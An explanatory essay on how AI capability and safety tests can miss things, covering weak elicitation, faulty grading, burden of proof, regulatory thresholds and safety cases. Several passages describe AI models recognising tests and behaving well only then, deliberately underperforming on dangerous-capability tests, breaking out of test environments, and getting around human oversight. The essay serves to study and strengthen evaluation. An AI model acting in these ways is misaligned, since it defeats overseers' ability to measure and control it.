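The study included another kind of trial, in which Ferrara disturbed the activations in a random direction. This was meant to show whether a model notices a particular change or only general damage. For three models, the preprint gives enough figures to compare how often they reported a change:

| Model | Sham trial | Targeted alteration | Random disturbance |
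|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% | 7% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 95% | 100% |

GLM-4-9B hardly responded to the targeted alterations, but it reported a change far more often after a random disturbance than in sham trials. Its yes-or-no answers would have an AUROC of about 0.67 for that comparison. This may not be introspection. For six of the eight models, including this one, Ferrara matched the random disturbances to the targeted alterations by size rather than effect, so the random disturbances may have done more damage. They may also have made the models more likely to say "yes" in general, which Lindsey's unrelated questions would have revealed. But the figures do show that a model's answers can depend on what happens to its activations, so the null result applies only to the targeted alterations.

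Confidence ratings are another exception. Ferrara asked the models how sure they were of their answers. Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", but its average confidence was 0.86 in sham trials and 0.62 in altered ones. These ratings distinguish the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Ferrara picked out this result as the largest of eight, but it survives a correction for eight comparisons if the ratings are independent. A disturbed model might be less confident about everything, so this isn't proof of introspection either. But a tester who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed a signal in the model's output.

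The study also did not repeat Lindsey's experiment. Ferrara altered or removed activations instead of injecting concepts, and used eight models that Lindsey had not tested. Macar and colleagues injected concepts into two larger open-weight models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, and both models detected some of them without false reports. These results are compatible with Ferrara's because the models and interventions differed. Ferrara writes that the question remains open for larger and closed models, although the preprint's abstract describes the study as a test of the claim that models can introspect.

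### Faulty grading

A test can also miss a capability because it marks correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a bug description and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

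OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, a programmer who solved all 500 correctly could score as low as 84%. A developer's claim of a 90% success rate might then seem false, and adding more problems with similar faults would not help.

When problems are selected because models fail them, the main reason for those failures can change as models improve. Weak models fail many problems because they cannot solve them. Stronger models solve more of the problems with sound tests, so a growing share of their failures comes from faulty tests. A grading error that hardly mattered for weak models can therefore account for most of a strong model's failures.

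The obvious positive control is the fix that the project's own programmers wrote, which comes with each problem. It would not have revealed these faults, because the benchmark's creators had already confirmed that it passes the tests. A flawed test may accept that fix but reject a different one that works equally well. A better control is a correct solution written by someone who has not seen the original fix.

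The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Unlike the previous fault, this one can inflate scores, since a model may pass by remembering a solution. The benchmark could therefore underestimate a model on some problems and overestimate it on others, and the errors would not necessarily cancel out.

### Weak elicitation

A system's score always depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and training that testers use to draw out what it can do. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Each score came from a different harness, the program that connects the model to the puzzles and manages the record of what has happened so far. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with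 the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing that record.

Both scores date from the same day, so the model had not improved in between. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same treatment, but the higher score matters more for a claim that Astra cannot do something. Anyone who had seen only the 62.7% might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond the model.

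The introspection studies contain another example. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the pattern of activations associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B, the share of injected concepts it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the change had only made the model more willing to say "yes", both rates should have risen by similar amounts.

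They also found that requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara required a fixed format from every model, which may have hidden some ability. The length limit did interfere with one model, Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. With a limit of 128 tokens, it ran out of space and produced only 5 usable replies in 384 trials. Ferrara attributed this to the elicitation and left the model out of the results. If the scoring program had counted missing answers as failures, the same data would have looked like a clear null result.

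Training is the most powerful form of elicitation, but it can also teach a model something new. Macar and colleagues trained a small addition to Gemma3-27B, which raised its detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. They conclude that the model already had an ability that ordinary prompts had not drawn out. Ferrara's trained copy improved just as much, but Ferrara takes this only as evidence that the test works and concludes that the untrained model lacks the ability. Neither result shows which interpretation is right. The experiment with refusals is better evidence for a hidden ability because it involved no practice at detecting injections.

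A tester who wants an upper bound on a model's abilities can tolerate some ambiguity about whether training revealed an ability or added it. If training added it, the bound will be too high, which is an error on the cautious side.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how well a model might do in actual use. Barnett and Thiergart hold the opposite view, that evaluations establish only lower bounds. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the essay is mostly about the conditions the procedure has to meet.

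Like Barnett and Thiergart, the essay treats misuse by people as the simpler case, because a red team only has to be at least as capable as the users it stands in for. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. The team's result stops being a reliable upper bound on what users can do with the model as people discover better prompts and tools, but a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test and withdraw the model if necessary.

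It is harder to bound what a model might do by itself in situations unlike the test. One method is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with any request. This works only if the developer has identified everything that could hold the model back and that training removed it. Reluctance to do harm is a fairly easy case if the training included some dangerous tasks.

The other method is to train the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. Redwood Research lists two main conditions for this to work. Whatever makes the model underperform in the test must also affect it during training, and the training must penalise it for underperforming. The first condition can fail when there are few examples. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the cause of the underperformance may be present only in one of the five kept for testing.

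The second condition fails when the trainers cannot recognise or demonstrate the best work the model could do. In RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to copy the experts might abandon a strategy that suits it better and do worse than before. The essay treats this kind of ordinary failure as a serious concern and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

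### When the model recognises the test

When the expected result of a test is good behaviour, a subject that knows it is being tested is not really blind. Drug trials have a related problem, because patients may recognise a drug by its effects and work out which group they are in. The FDA recommends a blinded assessor in such cases, which keeps the scoring fair but does not prevent patients from knowing their group.

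A language model may recognise a test from details that the test's designers consider unimportant. In one experiment, Lindsey wrote the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Models can therefore sometimes tell their own words from words that someone else has inserted, so a safety test that writes part of the model's reply for it may be easy to recognise.

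Whether a model recognises a test matters less for most claims that it has a capability, because a model that knows it is taking a mathematics test still has to solve the problems. But a model that usually gives harmless answers when it recognises a test may give harmful ones elsewhere, and its test results will then be misleading.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary requests but never when it recognises a test. A run of 299 prompts with no harmful answers would normally exclude a rate of 1%. If the model recognises 80% of the prompts as tests, its rate of harmful answers in the test falls to 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. The developer would need about 1,500 prompts instead, and would have to know how many of them the model recognises. If the model recognises them all, adding more prompts doesn't help. A model might also deliberately underperform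 in a test of a dangerous capability, and its failure would then not be evidence that it lacks the capability.

The usual positive control, a model known to give harmful answers in the test, shows that the prompts and scoring can detect such answers. Because this model misbehaves even while being tested, it doesn't show that the test would catch a model that behaves well only in tests. A developer can get more relevant evidence by building tests from real requests and comparing the results with a sample of the model's ordinary conversations. If harmful answers are more common in the conversations than on similar test prompts, the test has underestimated the rate.

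## Who has to prove what

Many tests end without a clear answer, and someone must still decide whether a company may advertise a product or release a model. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so a jury in doubt must acquit, even if it thinks the defendant is probably guilty. The choice of null hypothesis has the same effect in a statistical test, because testers keep the null hypothesis unless the data provide enough evidence to reject it.

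### One result under two null hypotheses

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at some harmful task in more than 5% of attempts, and a tester runs 100 independent trials. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the model would succeed 10 or more times in 2.8% of such tests, and at most once in 3.7% of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester can conclude that the rate is above the threshold after 10 or more successes, and below it after 0 or 1, but can conclude neither after 2 to 9.

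Say the model succeeds four times. The data don't reject either regulator's null hypothesis. The regulator whose null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 5% lets the developer release the model, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The regulator whose null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 5% makes the developer wait, because the developer has not shown that the model is safe.

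| True success rate | Chance of showing it is below 5% | Chance of an inconclusive result | Chance of showing it is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 93.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

The burden of proof matters most for models near the threshold, where an inconclusive result is almost certain. It matters less as the number of trials grows. With 1,000 trials, only observed rates between about 4% and 6% would be inconclusive, compared with 2% to 9% here.

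The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, is a separate choice. At a 1% significance level, at least 12 successes would be needed to show that the rate is above 5%, and only zero successes would show that it is below. A stricter standard makes more results inconclusive, so it hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

### Advertising a capability

A company that advertises a capability usually has to be able to show that its product has it. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, applied this rule to Workado, which sold a program for telling AI-generated text from human writing. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text, but testing found around 53% accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text.

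The likely reason was the training data. The FTC's complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, alleged that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built the model and had never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers usually submitted.

The FTC's complaint alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it when making it. The FTC needed evidence about the detector to show that the claim was false, but it could show that the claim was unsubstantiated by examining only the evidence Workado had at the time. The second allegation would have applied even if nobody had tested the detector, and a good result in a later test would not have answered it.

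In this case the first objection was also easy to support. A detector that is right 98% of the time would get three or more texts wrong out of ten in only about one test in 1,200, so a test that small could have refuted the claim. Showing that the detector was useless takes far more evidence. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, as saying that the detector did "no better than a coin toss". The complaint put its accuracy at 53.2%, and a test would need about 660 texts to distinguish that from 50%.

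The comparison with a coin also depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC's analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, which may mean the share of that text the detector flagged. If the detector flagged 53% of AI-generated text and never flagged human writing, it would be right about 77% of the time on an even mixture, far better than a coin. The FTC press release instead describes the figure as accuracy on general-purpose content. The advertised 98% would be wrong on either reading.

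Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). For 20 years, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence of sufficient quantity, quality and timeliness. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order does not specify a number of trials or a minimum accuracy. It also doesn't stop Workado from selling a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as the company doesn't mislead anyone about it.

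### A test that the claimant passes when the judges fail

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. The machine is usually said to pass if judges can't tell the difference, so the claimant benefits from a null result.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two such experiments with different groups of participants. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

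The results for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa are different kinds of evidence. GPT-4.5's score was significantly above 50%, so the judges detected a difference between the model and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from 50%, which is a null result. A small or careless experiment would have been more likely to produce a null result like LLaMa's and less likely to produce a significant one like GPT-4.5's.

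As in the photograph test, too few trials can hide the judges' real ability to tell the difference. If judges can pick out the human 60% of the time, the machine passes 87% of the time in a test of 20 conversations but 14% of the time in a test of 200. A developer who wanted a pass could also shorten the conversations or recruit judges who didn't care about the outcome.

ELIZA and GPT-4o serve as positive controls here. The judges recognised both as machines most of the time, so they were paying some attention, and five minutes was enough to expose a poor imitation. Five minutes may not be enough to expose a good one, so the 56% result supports a claim only about five-minute conversations with judges like these.

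A fairer rule would put the burden of proof back on the claimant. For example, the experimenters could set a margin by requiring evidence that judges pick the machine at least 45% of the time. A small test would usually fail because its confidence interval would extend below 45%. LLaMa scored above 50%, so it might well have passed under this rule too, depending on the number of conversations.

### "No evidence of danger" and "danger ruled out"

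In the example with 100 trials, a developer could truthfully say that there was no evidence of a rate above 5% after any result from 0 to 9 successes, but that it had ruled out such a rate only after 0 or 1. The two statements sound similar in a press release, but if the model's true rate were 10%, the developer could make the first 45% of the time and the second almost never.

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the stronger statement. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), applied to models that had reached this threshold and, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4, to models that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it.

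Opus 4 fell into this gap. It did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore applied them while it continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model was below the threshold. It had found Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold not to need them, and Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold either.

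Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. One reason, shown in the table of success rates, is that a model with a 1% success rate will probably produce a clear result in 100 trials, but one with a 4% rate will probably need thousands.

At the same time, Anthropic said that it had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safety measures. If so, outsiders need to know which capability would trigger the ASL-4 measures and how Anthropic tested for it, but they don't need the list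 of measures to check Anthropic's claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company chose the rating as a precaution and wrote in the system card, the safety report for the release, that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A rule that required proof of danger would have allowed OpenAI to release the system without the extra safeguards that came with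 the rating.

The same question arose at the higher threshold in August 2026, when OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The safeguards were more expensive this time because they applied before there was any product to sell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that work involving Astra had to meet the strictest security standards, and that a significant number of jobs were still on hold 11 days later because they didn't. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

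The doubt ended on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent more than three weeks handling a Critical model under weaker controls. One case doesn't show that precautionary ratings are usually right, and a company that gives them readily will sometimes pay for safeguards it didn't need.

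### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof for a whole argument instead of a single test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for the most advanced AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

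The simplest kind of safety case for AI rests on inability, which means that the system couldn't cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. An inability argument about help for novices might run as follows:

1. A novice could not make the weapon without help in solving laboratory problems.
2. A model good enough to give that help would answer at least half of a certain set of laboratory questions correctly.
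3. With thorough elicitation, the model answers fewer than half.
4. So the model cannot give a novice the help needed to make the weapon.

This is the argument from failure with an extra premise about the threat, but the burden of proof is different. Outside a safety case, a critic who doubts the second premise might have to produce a model that fails the questions and still helps novices. In a safety case, the developer has to show that such a model is unlikely, and the argument fails if the developer can't.

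Writing the argument out also shows how doubts add up. If each of the three premises has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. A developer that wants 95% confidence in the conclusion therefore needs more than 95% confidence in each premise. The statistical test supports only the third.

Once a model answers most of the questions, its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and has to argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes this approach. It was published on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which the company's models broke out of their test environments. The guidelines propose requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns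 from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines rest on alignment training (teaching a model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels of recognition at which training must stop. That would address the problem of models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

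Several of the detailed rules cover what happens when nobody is sure. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, each senior reviewer of a safety case should be able to veto the run, and training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Under OpenAI's similar August rules, staff had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an urgent alert was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

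Separate vetoes make it harder to approve any run, whether dangerous or safe. Suppose each of three reviewers overlooks a serious problem 30% of the time and objects to a sound case 5% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will overlook the problem only 2.7% of the time, but at least one will object to a sound case 14% of the time. In practice, they read the same document and are likely to miss the same things, so the chance that all three overlook a problem is probably higher than 2.7%.

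Containment also involves absence claims, such as the claim that a model has no way out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the system meant to hold them. If they fail, the value of that null result depends on how good they are at escaping. It is reasonable evidence that the system can hold models of about the same strength, and weaker evidence that it can hold a more capable model still in training.

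The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, places a comparable duty on companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to go ahead only if they determine that the large-scale risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They also agree to run rigorous evaluations that draw out a model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could. A weak test that finds nothing should therefore not be enough for a release. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can lighten its burden by choosing lenient criteria.

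OpenAI is one of the companies that have connected their procedures to the code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), applies the company's assessments of large-scale risks to models it has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

### Whether proof of absence is a fair demand

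Developers can correctly object that they cannot prove that no prompt will ever produce a harmful answer. A regulator who demanded that proof would in effect be banning the system. If the regulator instead sets a threshold for the success rate, a finite number of trials can meet the demand. Excluding a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence, for example, takes 59 trials without a success, and a developer knows before it starts what result it needs.

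A demand that a finite trial could meet can still be impractical, particularly when the trial involves people. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of novices without chatbots completed the core tasks. If chatbots made no difference, a new trial would need nearly 600 people in each group for a 90% chance of excluding a doubling of the odds of success. That is more than seven times the size of the Active Site trial, which occupied four people for over a year. Developers often release new models within months, so most models would be obsolete before such a trial ended. A regulator who wants evidence sooner has to accept a looser threshold or a quicker substitute, such as written questions. If the regulator accepts a substitute, the developer also has to show that it predicts what novices would do.

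The threshold also has to allow for users who are better than the testers at getting results from the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing an early version of OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no test team can draw out everything that the internet will after release, so companies should set their thresholds accordingly. If a developer expects users to succeed twice as often as its testers, it should rule out a success rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, which takes 119 clean trials instead of 59. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" allows for a similar margin. The 60 extra trials add little work for simple tests, but the factor of two is a guess that the developer would have to defend.

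Another objection is that the demand would keep useful systems off the market. That depends on what happens to developers that fail to meet it. Anthropic could not rule out danger from Opus 4 and released it anyway, with additional filters for dangerous questions about weapons. The filters block some legitimate questions and make the model more expensive to run, but most users still got a better model. The objection is much stronger when the penalty is a ban or applies to training, since a paused training run benefits nobody.

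A company that accepts the burden alone may also lose business to rivals that don't. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards in November 2026, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without enforcement, a developer that fails to demonstrate its safeguards faces no penalty, so the proposal does not yet create a burden of proof.

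### Weighing the two errors

If we rely on a burden of proof, we treat all inconclusive results alike, even though 2 successes out of 100 are very different evidence from 9. Suppose every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test. After 2 successes, there is an 11% chance that the true rate is above 5%. After 4 the chance is 43%, and after 9 it is 97%.

Someone willing to put a number on the harm from each possible mistake can use these probabilities directly. Restricting the model is the better choice if the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm from missing the danger, exceeds the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the harm from restricting it needlessly.

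| Missing a danger, compared with a needless restriction | Restrict if the probability of danger is above | Successes out of 100 that lead to a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 91% | 8 or more |
| Equally bad | 50% | 5 or more |
| 10 times as bad | 9% | 2 or more |
| 100 times as bad | 1% | 1 or more |

These figures also show how bad one kind of error must be, relative to the other, to justify each burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the rate is below 5%, the restriction applies at 2 or more successes. That suits someone who thinks a missed danger is between about 8 and 27 times as bad as a needless restriction. If the regulator has to prove that the rate is above 5%, the restriction applies only at 10 or more successes, which suits someone who thinks a needless restriction is over 30 times as bad as a missed danger. That view might be sensible for a program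 that occasionally writes rude text, but it is hard to defend for one that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

The result of the calculation depends on its assumptions. A person who had seen ten similar models fail completely would start with a much lower probability of danger and might not restrict this one after 2 successes. People also disagree about the losses on each side. OpenAI can estimate fairly well what a two-week pause would cost, but nobody can say with much confidence how much harm an attack would do, or how many attacks a restriction would prevent. A burden of proof avoids this dispute by fixing the rule in advance, but it treats 2 successes and 9 in the same way.

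A decision-maker often has to choose between the errors only temporarily. If more trials are easy to run, it makes sense to follow 4 successes out of 100 with another thousand trials. The burden of proof then determines only what happens until the results are in. Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards during the tests and keeping the option of removing them afterwards.

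### Testers who benefit from finding nothing

The burden of proof also affects how hard people try to find the truth. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in more than 5% of attempts, and that one model succeeds in 10% and another in 1%.

| Number of trials | Chance that the dangerous model escapes, if the regulator must prove danger | Chance that the safe model is cleared, if the developer must prove absence |
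|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 0% |
| 100 | 45% | 74% |
| 500 | under 1% | over 99% |

If the developer runs the test and a null result is enough for release, the developer of a dangerous model is better off running 20 trials than 500. Even without cheating, a developer may choose the small test because it is quicker and cheaper, and a manager who is satisfied with the result has no reason to ask for a larger one. If the developer has to prove absence, 20 trials are not enough, since even a perfect score doesn't rule out a 5% rate, and the developer of a safe model has a good reason to pay for 500.

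Reversing the null hypothesis does not correct for weak elicitation. Suppose the dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts with good prompts, but in only 1% with the prompts the developer uses. The test then has a 74% chance of clearing it after 100 trials and over 99% after 500, the same as for the safe model, so more trials make the wrong answer more likely. Whoever assigns the burden of proof therefore also has to require evidence that the test can find the capability, such as a positive control.

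A company claiming a capability, by contrast, gains from a test that is too easy or that resembles the training data more than customers' real work. A detector trained on scholarly abstracts, for example, would probably score best on scholarly abstracts. A company that wants both to advertise a model's skill in biology and to reassure the public about its dangers has a reason to try harder to elicit that skill for the advertisement than for the safety report. Readers can check for this by comparing the tools and number of attempts reported in each document.

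Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular result, but they need a definite claim to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that plans for auditors to verify companies' safety commitments put "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect better behaviour or only training to do well on those tests.

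OpenAI's November proposal has a related weakness. The company suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations to decide when a developer must demonstrate its safeguards. A developer can calculate perplexity over millions of words, so chance would hardly affect it and few models would fall in an inconclusive range. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. A developer that measures its own models this way could stay below the threshold, and so avoid having to prove anything, while the models continued to improve.
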